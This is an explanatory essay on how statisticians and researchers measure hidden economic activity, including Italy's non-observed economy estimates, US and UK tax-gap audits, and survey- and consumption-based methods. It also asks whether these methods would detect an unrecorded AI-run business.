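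Yao fills in the years between surveys using cash, labour force participation, GDP per head and electricity use. A MIMIC model allows for only one hidden variable, but Yao finds at least two. The first follows mainly cash and electricity and, under certain assumptions, corresponds to what a MIMIC model treats as the shadow economy. It doesn't significantly predict any of the six survey measures of informality that Yao tried. The second follows participation and GDP and predicts four of the six. Yao interprets the first as overall economic activity, which supports the old suspicion that the MIMIC variable might be something other than the shadow economy.

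In Yao's final estimates, more electricity use goes with slightly more informality, while more cash goes with slightly less, the opposite of what the currency-demand method assumes. Yao's estimates of informality fell between 2002 and 2021 in advanced and emerging economies but rose in low-income countries, whereas Medina and Schneider's estimates fell in every region. The two sets of estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Yao's are also uncertain because few countries have more than two or three surveys and the model explains only about 16 percent of the variation in the main survey measure.

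### Much electricity, little labour

The electricity method assumes that hidden production uses as much power per unit of value added as the rest of the economy. A hairdresser working from her kitchen uses much less, so the method would miss most of her output. It would overstate the output of a hidden business that consists mainly of machines. If a hidden computing business uses 1 percent of a country's electricity but produces 0.1 percent of its output, the method makes it look about ten times too large. Even fully registered data centres would inflate the estimate. If they push electricity growth to 3 percent while GDP grows by 2 percent, the method counts the extra percentage point as growth in the hidden economy.

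Indicators based on labour would show almost nothing of a hidden business without workers, because it can grow without anyone leaving an official job. In the growth model, hidden output comes only from labour, so the output of such a business is zero by definition. Night lights wouldn't help much either, since servers can run in a building without windows.

Individual meters are more useful than the national total. A power company can see that one house uses as much electricity as a small factory, although it can't tell what the machines produce or whether anyone declares the income. But if a business rents its computing, the electricity appears on the data centre's bill.

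## What statistical offices add to GDP for hidden activity

Statistical offices base their estimates, which Dell'Anno recommends as benchmarks, on much more detailed records than national totals for cash or electricity. An office can compare tax returns, social security files, business accounts and household interviews, and look for discrepancies.

Each kind of gap needs its own correction. The classification in Eurostat's *Non-observed economy in national accounts* (2006), from the European Union's statistical office, has seven types:

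| Type | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Producers who avoid registering in order to hide legal work | The hairdresser in her kitchen |
| N2 | Producers of illegal goods and services | A drug dealer |
| N3 | Producers who don't have to register | A family that grows its own vegetables |
| N4 | Registered companies that the surveys miss | A company founded after the office drew its sample |
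| N5 | Registered self-employed people whom the surveys miss | A freelance translator |
| N6 | Producers who report false figures | A restaurant that declares half its sales |
| N7 | Other gaps in the data | Tips |

Producers of types N4 to N6 are usually on an official register, so the state may already have the names and addresses of many businesses with non-observed production.

### Italy's 218 billion euros

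Istat, the Italian statistical office, publishes a breakdown every October. The data take almost two years to assemble, so the newest release, Istat's *Economia non osservata nei conti nazionali* (2026), covers 2024. It puts the non-observed economy at €218.2 billion, or 9.9 percent of GDP. hashtagsicilia's *Economia sommersa, in Italia un giro d'affari da quasi 200 miliardi* (2026) gives the components:

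| Component | 2023 (€ billion) | 2024 (€ billion) | 2024 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-declared sales and overstated costs | 108.2 | 107.6 | 4.9 |
| Unregistered labour | 77.2 | 80.3 | 3.6 |
| Undeclared rents, tips and balancing | 12.2 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Illegal activities | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 217.6 | 218.2 | 9.9 |

Italy's published GDP already includes all of this hidden activity. In Feige's identities, this activity is the adjustment, βN, not the amount by which GDP is too low.

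The total peaked at 12.5 percent of GDP in 2014 and fell to 10 percent in 2020. *Misure di contrasto all'evasione fiscale, sicurezza delle banche dati dell'anagrafe tributaria* (2026), Istat's evidence to parliament, says the decline is consistent with the introduction of electronic invoices and of cash registers linked to the tax authority, but that Istat's estimates can't directly measure the effect of a change in the law.

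### Under-declared sales

Almost half of the total comes from registered firms that misreport their sales or costs. Istat's *L'economia non osservata nei conti nazionali* (2025) explains the correction, which uses a database of the accounts of all active market businesses. The correction applies to non-agricultural firms with fewer than 100 workers.

In the smallest firms, the owner does much the same work as an employee. Istat compares the owner's declared income with what a similar employee earns, assuming that few people would run a business for less than they could earn in a job. Suppose employed electricians in a region earn €24,000. If a self-employed electrician there declares €14,000, Istat adds €10,000 to his value added. It makes no correction for certain owners with very little business, such as those who are over 70 or have a pension or another job. It also adjusts the benchmark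 for the state of the economy, so that it doesn't mistake low income in a bad year for evasion.

For larger firms, Istat combines indicators of structure, costs and performance into a single score. It uses a statistical model to set a cut-off for each industry and firm size, and treats firms on the wrong side of it as under-declaring. It then raises each of these firms' value added per worker until the firm's score reaches the cut-off. If that takes €8,000 per worker and the firm has five workers, Istat adds €40,000.

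Both corrections treat low earnings as a sign of concealment. Some firms earn little because they are badly run, and Istat may credit them with income they never had. But an electrician who earns €60,000 and declares €26,000 is above the benchmark, so Istat adds nothing for him. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

### Unregistered workers

Istat, Italy's statistical office, links its labour force survey to social security and other official files, person by person. If someone reports a job in the survey and the files contain no valid record of it, Istat counts the job as irregular. People who work off the books often admit it in the survey, since Istat can use their answers only for statistics. Istat adds separate estimates for groups the survey covers poorly, including undocumented migrants, domestic workers and drivers.

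Istat then converts these jobs into value added. For employees, it estimates what irregular workers earn relative to regular ones and adds the profit margin that similar firms make on regular labour. If regular builders earn €20,000 a year, irregular ones earn 80 percent of that, and the margin is 25 percent, then each irregular builder produces €16,000 × 1.25 = €20,000 of value added. A thousand of them add €20 million to GDP. For the irregular self-employed, Istat uses the value added per worker of similar registered firms.

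In 2024 irregular labour was equivalent to 3.28 million full-time workers, or 13.1 percent of all labour. Dividing the €80.3 billion by that number gives about €24,500 per full-time equivalent worker. The true average is somewhat higher, because the count includes people in illegal trades, whose output Istat lists separately. Teleborsa's *Istat, economia non osservata a 218,2 miliardi nel 2024 (9,9% del Pil)* (2026) reports that the irregular share reaches 41.4 percent in personal services, which include domestic work, and 18.4 percent in agriculture. The underground economy, which is the total without illegal activities, makes up 30.7 percent of value added in personal services but only 1.4 percent in intermediate goods, energy and waste.

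These figures suggest that hidden production in Italy consists mostly of a very large number of small amounts, but this is partly a result of the method. The correction for under-declaration leaves out firms with 100 or more workers. Istat makes the labour estimate by industry and firm size, and says the results can't be attributed to any single business. If one firm employed 10,000 of the irregular workers, the published figures would look the same.

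### Balancing supply and use

A third check compares the supply of each product with its use:

domestic output + imports = purchases by businesses + household consumption + investment + exports

Suppose restaurants report sales of 80, but households report spending 90 in restaurants and businesses another 5, a gap of 15. If the statistical office has already added 12 for under-declared sales and unregistered waiters, only 3 remains to be explained. Adding the full 15 as well would count the 12 twice.

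Istat puts this remaining gap in its third component, along with rents and tips. Istat says the gap contains hidden production and ordinary statistical error, in proportions it can't identify. It estimates undeclared rents by subtracting the rents landlords declare from an estimate of all rents paid. It estimates tips as a percentage of spending in hotels, restaurants and personal services.

Statistical offices make a separate correction for value added tax (VAT) that sellers collect but keep. Suppose a mechanic charges €122 for a repair, including €22 of VAT, and doesn't record the sale. He keeps the tax the customer paid, so his value added is €22 higher. If they agree on €100 in cash with no invoice, nobody pays the €22 and there is nothing to add. Istat starts by assuming that sellers charge VAT on unrecorded sales to consumers but not on those to other businesses, then adjusts both assumptions.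 For sales between businesses, it uses mismatches between the electronic invoices that firms issue and receive.

Italy adds nothing for informal production or for gaps in its registers. Istat considers both negligible because its registers cover about 14 million economic operators.

Most of these corrections would miss an unrecorded AI-run enterprise. If it had no workers, it wouldn't appear in the labour survey, and if it weren't registered, Istat would have no accounts to correct. Only balancing could capture its output, and Istat would then probably attribute that output to under-reporting by known businesses in the same industry.

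### Drugs, prostitution and cigarettes

International rules require countries to count illegal production in GDP, but many European countries left it out until 2014. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, common guidelines became compulsory for EU members that year. The guidelines matter because the EU uses national accounts to calculate what its members pay.

In practice, Istat's estimate of illegal activity covers only drugs, prostitution and tobacco smuggling. In 2024, drugs accounted for €14.9 billion of value added, prostitution for €4.2 billion and smuggled cigarettes for €0.6 billion. Consumers spent €22.5 billion on all three, which is more than the value added because sellers also pay for supplies. Istat warns that its estimate doesn't measure the income of organised crime, which has other illegal trades and also owns legal businesses.

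Feige reports that illegal activities added from 0.1 percent of GDP in Germany to 1 percent in Italy, with Poland at 0.7 percent and Spain at 0.9 percent. In the United Kingdom, drugs and prostitution added between £7 billion and £11 billion a year from 1997 to 2009, or about 0.7 percent of GDP. These amounts are too small to explain much of the difference between the official estimates and Schneider's.

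### Schneider's estimates beside the official ones

Feige compared estimates that Schneider published in 2013 with the official GDP adjustments of 37 countries. Schneider's estimates are larger in every country, though they should be smaller, because his definition covers only underground production while the official adjustments also cover illegal and informal production. On average, his estimates are two and a half times the official figures in 24 countries of the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, and about eight times in the other 13.

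The eightfold difference is an average of ratios, and a few very small official figures raise it. For example, Turkey's official adjustment was 1.7 percent, while Schneider's estimate was 31 percent. The simple means for those 13 countries are 21.0 percent for Schneider and 5.8 percent for the statistical offices, a difference of 15 percentage points. In the eastern group, the means are 40.0 and 18.3 percent, so the gap is wider, at 22 points, although the ratio is smaller.

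If Schneider is right and published GDP already includes the official adjustment, GDP is too low by the difference between the two figures. The last column repeats the calculation after the 35 percent deduction that Schneider later made for materials, illegal activities and unpaid work:

| Country | Schneider (% of GDP) | Official (% of GDP) | Still missing if Schneider is right | After his deduction |
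|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.8 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Sweden | 19.2 | 1.3 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Austria | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Italy | 27.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Poland | 28.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Georgia | 68.1 | 32.0 | 36.1 | 12.3 |
| Albania | 35.1 | 31.7 | 3.4 | −8.9 |

The deduction closes most of the gap in Italy and Poland. In Austria and Albania it exceeds the gap, which would mean that statisticians have added more hidden production than exists. The average gap falls to just under 8 percentage points in both groups of countries, which is still large. A strict comparison would make it larger, because the official figures also include illegal and informal production.

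Schneider's estimates are hardest to defend for Sweden. If almost 18 percent of GDP were missing from the Swedish accounts, statisticians would have overlooked it in measuring both what firms sell and what people buy. Swedish households would also be consuming, saving or investing far more than the records show. It is more plausible that most of this production is already in the data or doesn't exist.

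If the official figures are right, the unrecorded economy is close to zero. But Schneider's figure could still be roughly right for production hidden from the tax authority, while the official one is right for production missing from the statistics. Cagan's wartime estimate is an example of this.

The OECD handbook, written by statisticians, criticises estimates like Schneider's as "spectacularly high measures, which attract much attention from politicians and newspapers". It says outsiders turn to the models behind them mainly because statistical offices don't explain how they compile GDP. The OECD later surveyed its members' methods, and *Summary of the OECD Survey on Measuring the Non-Observed Economy* (Gyomai, 2012) reports the results. In 2014, Gyomai and Peter van de Ven suggested, in a passage Feige quotes, that publishing official estimates regularly might keep policymakers from relying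 on the models instead.

### How far to trust the official figures

The 27 offices that sent Feige time series didn't say which method they had used, how reliable the results were or which estimates had gone into published GDP. The differences between neighbours are hard to explain. Estonia's figure is about half the figure for Latvia or Lithuania, and Kazakhstan's is twice Kyrgyzstan's. The printed tables can also contain errors. For example, the United Nations listed Kyrgyzstan's adjustment for 1999 as 48 percent instead of 13.

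Offices may also face pressure over their results, because grants and debt limits depend on GDP. Outsiders can't easily check the results because they have no access to confidential tax and social security files. Istat consulted academics, the Bank of Italy and the tax agency when it designed its current methods, and it describes those methods in some detail. This is more openness than Feige found elsewhere, but nobody outside Istat can repeat the calculation.

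Feige's strongest evidence that adjustments for hidden activity are uncertain comes from *Non-observed economy in national accounts* (2008), a survey of 43 countries by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland and Norway each reported one adjustment for GDP measured by output and another for GDP measured by spending. The output adjustments were about twice as large. Both approaches should give the same GDP, so Feige takes the difference as a sign that the estimates need more work.

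The output and spending approaches should give the same GDP, but they may need different adjustments for hidden activity. If true output is 110 and firms report 95, the output approach needs an adjustment of 15. If the spending data show 103, because buyers have less to hide, the spending approach needs only 7. An adjustment measures the gap in the data an office uses, so it can be small in a country with plenty of hidden work if those data already include that work. Comparing countries by their adjustments is therefore risky unless they use the same approach.

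### The American 1.3 trillion dollars

In Feige's table, the adjustment for the United States is 0.8 percent of GDP. But according to a footnote in the same paper, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, made "misreporting adjustments" of $1.3 trillion in 2011. GDP was about $15.6 trillion that year, so these adjustments were more than 8 percent of GDP, about ten times the figure in the table.

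Feige doesn't break down the $1.3 trillion, but he lists the types of income the adjustments cover: the income of unincorporated businesses outside farming, corporate profits, interest, and certain wages. The Bureau gets much of its data on these from tax returns, which understate income, and uses the results of tax audits to correct them. Its headline GDP, however, is the sum of spending by consumers, businesses, government and foreign buyers, and most of the data for it come from business surveys and trade records rather than tax returns. The 0.8 percent is probably an adjustment to the spending data, although Feige doesn't say so in his table. If so, both figures can be right, because Americans could leave an amount equal to 8 percent of GDP off their tax returns while less than 1 percent was missing from the sales data.

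The $1.3 trillion is also close to Schneider's estimate of 8.8 percent of GDP. The match may be a coincidence, since the adjustments include corporate profits and interest, which have little to do with cash-in-hand work. But it is consistent with the possibility that his US figure, if it measures anything, measures income that is hidden from the tax authority but already counted in the national accounts.

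The Bureau also adds up all incomes to get gross domestic income (GDI). Every dollar that someone spends on production is income for someone else, so GDI should equal GDP. The difference is the statistical discrepancy:

statistical discrepancy = GDP (from spending) − GDI (from income)

Some countries adjust their data until the income and spending measures of GDP match, but the United States publishes the difference, which has usually been within about 2 percent of GDP in either direction. In the first estimates for 2023, income was roughly 2 percent of GDP below spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revised income upward in September 2024, which removed most of that gap. Without the adjustments for misreporting, income in 2011 would have been about 8 percent below spending. The spending data therefore seem to include most of the production behind the income that taxpayers hide.

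A small discrepancy between the income and spending measures doesn't prove that GDP is complete. A cleaner who takes cash and appears in no business survey is missing from both measures, so her work doesn't change the difference between them. The American spending data are less likely to capture such work than a household survey would be, because they come largely from sellers. Sellers have less reason to lie to a statistician than to a tax inspector, but a seller who wants to stay hidden will avoid both.

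The discrepancy also includes sampling errors, late data and differences in timing, which can mask a good deal of hidden activity. American GDP is now over $30 trillion, so 1 percent of it is more than $300 billion. A hidden business with value added of $1 billion would be less than a three-hundredth of that. It would be too small to notice even if the Bureau recorded everything the business's customers spent there and none of the business's income.

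## Evidence from tax audits and household surveys

Researchers use tax audits and surveys to collect data on individual people and firms, then scale up what they find. National totals can't show who hides income or how much each person hides.

### Drawing taxpayers at random

Tax inspectors usually pick the returns that look most suspicious, so their ordinary results would overstate evasion among taxpayers in general. In a random audit programme, the tax authority examines a random sample of returns and scales the findings up to all taxpayers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this in the United States, as does HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) in the United Kingdom.

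According to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024), about 26 percent of returns filed by the self-employed and small partnerships for 2016–17 to 2019–20 understated the tax due, and the share rose to 39 percent for 2020–21. About two in five of the incorrect returns for 2020–21 understated the tax by less than £500.

Random audits cover only people who file returns. HMRC separately estimates the tax lost to "ghosts", who declare no income at all, and "moonlighters", who pay tax on a main job but not on their other earnings. Together they account for about £1.5 billion of the £13.7 billion in income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax that the 2024 edition of HMRC's tax gap estimates recorded as missing for 2022–23. HMRC gives the figure for ghosts its highest uncertainty rating. An unrecorded AI-run enterprise that filed no return would also be a ghost, and random audits would miss it however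 good the examiners were.

### What the examiners miss

Examiners don't find all missing tax, so tax authorities multiply the amounts found by a factor above one. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) gives a factor of 1.908 for self-employed people, with a lower value of 1 and an upper value of 3.075. If examiners find £100 of missing tax, the central estimate is £190.80, nearly half of which is tax they didn't find, and the range is £100 to £307.50.

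HMRC borrowed these factors from the IRS, which derived them from audits in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Examiners first worked without documents from third parties such as banks, and the IRS then compared their findings with the documents. If examiners found $50 of undeclared interest where the documents showed $100, the factor would be 2. But the comparison doesn't cover cash income that left no document, which is probably where examiners miss the most.

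The IRS now uses detection-controlled estimation, which relies on differences between examiners. If one examiner typically finds $1,000 in returns where the best examiner would find $2,000, the method doubles the first examiner's findings. It needs at least 15 similar cases per examiner, and the IRS had to pool six years of audits, at about 13,000 returns a year, to get enough. HMRC tried the method but had too few cases. The method also treats the best examiner's results as the truth, although every examiner might miss well-hidden income.

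For some of its estimates, HMRC has asked panels of experienced auditors how much they think audits miss. The auditors answer anonymously in three rounds, seeing the group's average between rounds, and HMRC uses the average from the third. The answers tend to converge, but this may be only because the auditors move towards the average they have just seen. HMRC concedes that nobody can replicate the result.

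### The Danish experiment

The clearest evidence about who evades taxes comes from Denmark. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the country's tax authority to study a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

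The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported to the tax authority. Of the income that only the taxpayer reported, they had failed to declare around 40 percent. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, so the overall rate was low:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.3%

Employees and the self-employed might differ in honesty as well as in opportunity, so the two rates alone don't prove that third-party reporting prevents evasion. The letters threatening an audit provide better evidence. People who received one declared more of their self-reported income, but the threat had no effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because there was almost nothing left to declare. Social and personal characteristics explained little of the evasion once Kleven and colleagues controlled for the kind of income people had.

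The 0.3 percent applies only to income that a third party reported. If a builder pays his labourer in cash and tells nobody, there is no report to compare with the labourer's return, and an auditor may never learn of the job. The Danish rates include only what auditors found, without a multiplier.

### Tax gaps in the United States and Britain

A tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and firms legally owe and the tax they pay. The newest American figure, a projection for 2022, is $696 billion, or about 15 percent of the tax due (IRS 2024). Understated tax on returns filed on time made up $539 billion, while $63 billion came from people who didn't file on time and $94 billion from people who declared the right tax but didn't pay it on time. The IRS expected to collect $90 billion eventually, which would leave $606 billion. The projection applies behaviour seen in audits for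 2014–2016 to the taxpayers of 2022, so it doesn't reflect any change in honesty since then.

An update for 2023 was due in autumn 2025, but the IRS has delayed it, writes Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson, who set up a research programme at the IRS, also gives the accuracy of reporting for the most and least visible kinds of income. The other two rows are IRS estimates for 2014–2016:

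| What the IRS receives from third parties | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, and tax withheld in advance | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Substantial reports | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Few or none | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% |

The pattern is the same in both countries, but the American 55 percent, unlike the Danish 40 percent, includes an estimate of what examiners missed, so the difference between the figures is weak evidence about which country's taxpayers are more honest.

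HMRC's latest estimate for Britain, in *Tax gaps* (2026), is that £59.2 billion of tax went unpaid in 2024–25, or 6.4 percent of the £924.4 billion due. Small businesses account for 62 percent of the gap, large businesses for 12 percent and criminals for 8 percent. The gap is 4.0 percent for income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax together, 6.6 percent for VAT and 18.1 percent for corporation tax. In *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026), the campaign group TaxWatch calculates much higher gaps among the smallest traders, at 45 percent of small companies' corporation tax and 29 percent of the tax due from business owners who file personal returns.

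Much unpaid tax results from carelessness or error rather than concealment. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 35 percent of the gap to carelessness, 16 percent to honest error and 12 percent to evasion, although HMRC counts the hidden economy and criminal attacks separately from evasion. Carelessness is also hard to distinguish from evasion, since an examiner can see that a trader left out a sale but not whether the omission was deliberate.

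HMRC's tax gap estimates can change substantially after they are first published. HMRC put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8 percent in 2024, 5.7 percent in 2025 and 6.6 percent in 2026, a total increase of more than a third. It now rates the uncertainty as "high" or "very high" for about half of the total, and recommends paying more attention to trends than to levels. But the revisions have also changed the trend. The 2025 edition showed the gap falling in recent years, while TaxWatch points out that the 2026 edition shows it rising.

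### Sophisticated evasion at the top

Random audits are good at finding income that a plumber failed to report, but much worse at finding income that passes through a foreign account or a chain of partnerships, because an examiner who starts with one person's return may see nothing wrong with it. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) compared American random audits with data from targeted enforcement, including programmes that pushed people to disclose offshore accounts. They found that the random audits missed most of the evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxable on the owners' personal returns.

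After correcting for sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect, Guyton and colleagues estimated that unreported income rises from 7 percent of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20 percent in the top 1 percent. Such evasion accounts for 6 percentage points of the top 1 percent's figure. To explain the pattern, they propose that good concealment has a fixed cost, such as the fees of lawyers and foreign banks, which is worth paying only for someone with a lot of income to hide and a fairly high chance of an audit.

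The correction is an estimate that depends on how much evasion Guyton and colleagues attribute to accounts and businesses that examiners did not trace. It still matters for any argument about large hidden businesses, because a low rate of detected evasion among rich people and complicated firms may mean either that they hide little or that examiners miss much of what they hide.

Governments have tried to close the offshore gap by having foreign banks report accounts to the owner's home country. HMRC's *Undisclosed foreign income in Self Assessment by UK residents, 2018 to 2019* used such reports on 3.9 million people. HMRC matched 82 percent of them to a tax record. Of those, 77 percent had declared foreign income consistent with the reports, and HMRC used random enquiries to examine the other 23 percent. A bank report doesn't always make income visible, because HMRC couldn't tell which taxpayer,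 if any, the accounts of the 0.7 million unmatched people belonged to.

The IRS warns that its projections don't fully represent corporate tax, pass-through businesses, foreign and illegal activities, or digital assets such as cryptocurrency, because it lacks the data. An online business that took payment in cryptocurrency through a foreign company would fall into several of these categories.

### From a tax gap to hidden income

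A tax gap measures missing tax as a percentage of tax due, not missing production as a share of GDP. It includes late payment and overstated deductions, which hide no income, and tax on capital gains, which aren't production. It leaves out hidden work by people who earn too little to owe tax.

A large tax gap among the self-employed can correspond to a small share of GDP. In 2024, HMRC estimated that 24.3 percent of the tax due from British business owners who file personal returns was missing in 2022–23, or £5.9 billion. If their hidden income would have been taxed at an average of 30 percent, they hid about £20 billion. That is less than 1 percent of British GDP, which was around £2.6 trillion.

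For the United States, a rough conversion takes three steps:

1. CRFB's *Primer*, from a budget research group in Washington, attributes at least 40 percent of the 2022 gap to under-reported income. That is 0.40 × $696 billion, or about $278 billion of tax.
2. If the average tax rate on this income would have been 25 percent, the hidden income is $278 billion ÷ 0.25, or about $1.1 trillion.
3. American GDP in 2022 was about $26 trillion, so the hidden income equals roughly 4.3 percent of GDP.

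The result is 5.3 percent with an average tax rate of 20 percent, and 3.6 percent with a rate of 30 percent. Applying the same calculation to all the tax missing from non-filers adds about 1 percentage point to the central figure. The quarter of the gap that CRFB can't assign to a cause must also include some hidden income, but some of the $1.1 trillion is capital gains and other income that isn't production.

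The audit-based estimate measures income hidden from the IRS, much of which published GDP already includes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also relied on tax audits for its $1.3 trillion of adjustments for 2011, so the two figures' similar size is expected and doesn't confirm either one.

### Food, loans and reported income

A household's food spending can reveal income it doesn't report. In *An Expenditure-Based Estimate of Britain's Black Economy*, Pissarides and Weber (1989) used this method to estimate hidden income from a 1982 survey of household spending. They assumed that everyone reports food spending accurately, that employees also report their income accurately, and that employees and the self-employed with the same true income and family characteristics spend the same on food.

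Let β be the income elasticity of food spending. If self-employed people's true income is k times what they report, they will spend more on food than employees with the same reported income, and

ln k = (log difference in food spending) ÷ β

If β is 0.3 and the self-employed spend 14 percent more on food than employees who report the same income, then ln k is ln 1.14 ÷ 0.3 = 0.131 ÷ 0.3 = 0.437, and k is about 1.55. These inputs are illustrative, but Pissarides and Weber also found an average k of 1.55, which means the self-employed had another £55 of income for every £100 they reported. Pissarides and Weber put the resulting hidden economy at about 5.5 percent of GDP.

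The estimate is sensitive to β, because dividing by a small elasticity magnifies any difference in food spending. With an elasticity of 0.4, the same 14 percent gives 1.39, and with 0.2 it gives 1.93. Part of the difference may also come from fluctuating earnings rather than hidden income, since a self-employed family in a bad year may buy its usual groceries out of savings. Pissarides and Weber adjusted for this, but the adjustment needs assumptions of its own. Assuming that employees report honestly lowers the estimate, because it treats their undeclared cash wages as zero.

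Lichard, Hanousek and Filer dropped that last assumption. They assume only that households which hide income have a larger gap between spending and reported income, and they use a statistical model to estimate each household's probability of hiding income. Schneider (2021), in *Do Different Estimation Methods Lead to Implausible Differences*, reports their results for 2008 as 17.6 percent of GDP in the Czech Republic and 22.9 percent in Slovakia. Lichard's earlier estimates for the same year, based on food spending, were 4.0 and 6.8 percent. The change in which households could be counted as hiding income, along with the other differences between the two methods, raised the Czech figure more than fourfold.

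In *Measuring Income Tax Evasion Using Bank Credit*, Artavanis, Morse and Tsoutsoura (2016) estimated true income from bank lending rather than household spending. Greek banks knew that self-employed customers earned more than they reported for tax, and lent accordingly. Using one large bank's files, Artavanis and colleagues calculated how much it lent wage earners per euro of income, then what income would justify its loans to the self-employed. If the bank lent wage earners €2 for every €1 of annual income and lent a doctor €100,000, she presumably earned about €50,000, regardless of what she reported.

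"Measuring Income Tax Evasion Using Bank Credit: Evidence from Greece" infers from bank lending that the self-employed hid 43 to 45 percent of their income. This was €28.2 billion in 2009, or about 12 percent of Greek GDP. Evasion was highest among professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If the bank considered self-employed people riskier than employees, it would have lent them less for the same true income, and the estimate would be too low. If some had wealth or family support that the bank's files didn't show, the estimate would be too high. Borrowers may also differ from people who never ask for a loan.

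The loans also show that the doctor hid her income from the tax office but wanted the bank to know about it. Any business that needs credit has the same reason to show its income to its lender. Consumption methods detect income only when a household spends it, so they would miss profits that stay inside a business.

### Asking managers

Putniņš and Sauka (2015), in *Measuring the Shadow Economy Using Company Managers*, survey the managers who decide what a firm declares. They ask the sensitive questions about firms in the manager's industry rather than the manager's own firm, so that managers can answer without admitting wrongdoing. The survey covers unreported profits, off-the-books employees and "envelope wages", the cash that employers pay on top of an official salary.

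If employers hide a share e of their workers and a share s of the salaries of the rest, then

hidden share of wages = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)

If firms hide 5 percent of their workers and 10 percent of the salaries of the rest, the hidden share of wages is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 percent. Putniņš and Sauka average this with the hidden share of profits, weighting each by its part in national income. If firms also hide 10 percent of profits, and wages and profits are equally large, 12.25 percent of the total is hidden.

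The 2021 edition of the shadow economy index for the Baltic countries estimated that Latvia had the largest shadow economy in 2020, at 25.5 percent of GDP, compared with 20.4 percent in Lithuania and 16.5 percent in Estonia. Latvia's figure had fallen from 38.1 percent in 2010 to 21.1 percent in 2012. The country was recovering from a deep recession at the time, but it is hard to believe that almost half of its hidden production disappeared in two years. Some of the fall may reflect a change in what managers believed about their competitors.

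Surveys of managers could understate or overstate the shadow economy. Managers may play down evasion even when asked about other firms, and unregistered businesses don't get a questionnaire. But applying the percentage reported for private firms to all of GDP would overstate the total, because schools and government offices have little reason to hide wages.

### Asking workers

The Rockwool Foundation, a Danish research body, asks people directly whether they have worked off the books, for how many hours and for what pay. Its surveys give some of the lowest estimates of any method. Schneider reports Lars Feld and Claus Larsen's results for Germany as 4.1 percent of GDP in 2001 and 3.1 percent in 2004 if each hour is valued at the official wage, and 1.3 and 1.0 percent if it is valued at the wage people said they received. The lower figures are closer to the national accounts' approach, which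 values production at the price the buyer paid.

People who break the law may not admit it to an interviewer, and illegal immigrants and others who live entirely from undeclared work are hard to reach. Household surveys also usually measure workers' pay, which leaves out their employers' profits. These problems make the estimates too low, but nobody knows by how much.

The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asks similar questions in every EU country. In the 2019 wave, about 3 percent of respondents said they had done undeclared paid work in the past year. About 10 percent said they had bought something that might have involved such work, and around a third knew someone who did undeclared work. These are shares of people, so they can't be compared with a percentage of GDP unless the survey also asks about hours and pay.

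The difference between doing such work and knowing someone who does matters for a survey that Schneider uses in his comparison. In 2015 the Lithuanian Free Market Institute and its partners questioned 6,000 people in Belarus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. Vytautas Žukauskas and Schneider estimated undeclared hours from the answers as

share of people × weekly undeclared hours × 52 × adult population

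The estimate for Poland used a share of 33 percent and 25.5 hours a week, and put undeclared wages at 24 percent of GDP. But Schneider's table describes the 33 percent as the proportion of people with friends or relatives in the shadow labour market. The formula treats all of these people as doing undeclared work themselves, which would mean that about nine million Poles worked more than 25 undeclared hours every week of the year.

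If each person knows ten others well and 4 percent of adults work off the books, the chance of knowing at least one such worker is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. So when 33 percent of respondents say they know someone who does undeclared work, the true share of adults doing it could be 4 percent, in which case the formula would overstate the hours about eightfold. The real error depends on how many people respondents had in mind and whether they answered honestly, but the method has a strong upward bias that the Rockwool surveys don't share.

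### Do the surveys support the MIMIC figures?

Schneider compares several of these results with his MIMIC estimates and concludes that they are often close, especially after he deducts about 35 percent for double counting. His best case is the three Baltic countries in 2015:

| Method (% of GDP, 2015) | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 26.2 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| MIMIC after the deduction | 17.0 | 15.3 | 16.8 |
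| Survey of managers | 14.9 | 21.3 | 15.0 |
| Survey of households | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 |

The adjusted MIMIC figures are within about 2 percentage points of the managers' estimates in Estonia and Lithuania. In Latvia the unadjusted figure is closer, and adjusting it downward widens the gap from 2.3 points to 6. Schneider counts both cases as agreement. But with two MIMIC figures and two surveys, at least one pair will often be close by chance. The methods also rank the countries differently, with Latvia's shadow economy the smallest of the three according to MIMIC and by far the largest according to managers.

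Changes over time are a better test of whether the two measures agree, because the deduction does not affect their direction. Between 2015 and 2017, Schneider's MIMIC estimates fell by about 2 percentage points in all three countries, while the managers' index rose from 14.9 to 18.2 percent in Estonia, from 15.0 to 18.2 in Lithuania and from 21.3 to 22.0 in Latvia. The measures moved in opposite directions, although two years is a short period and both series are noisy.

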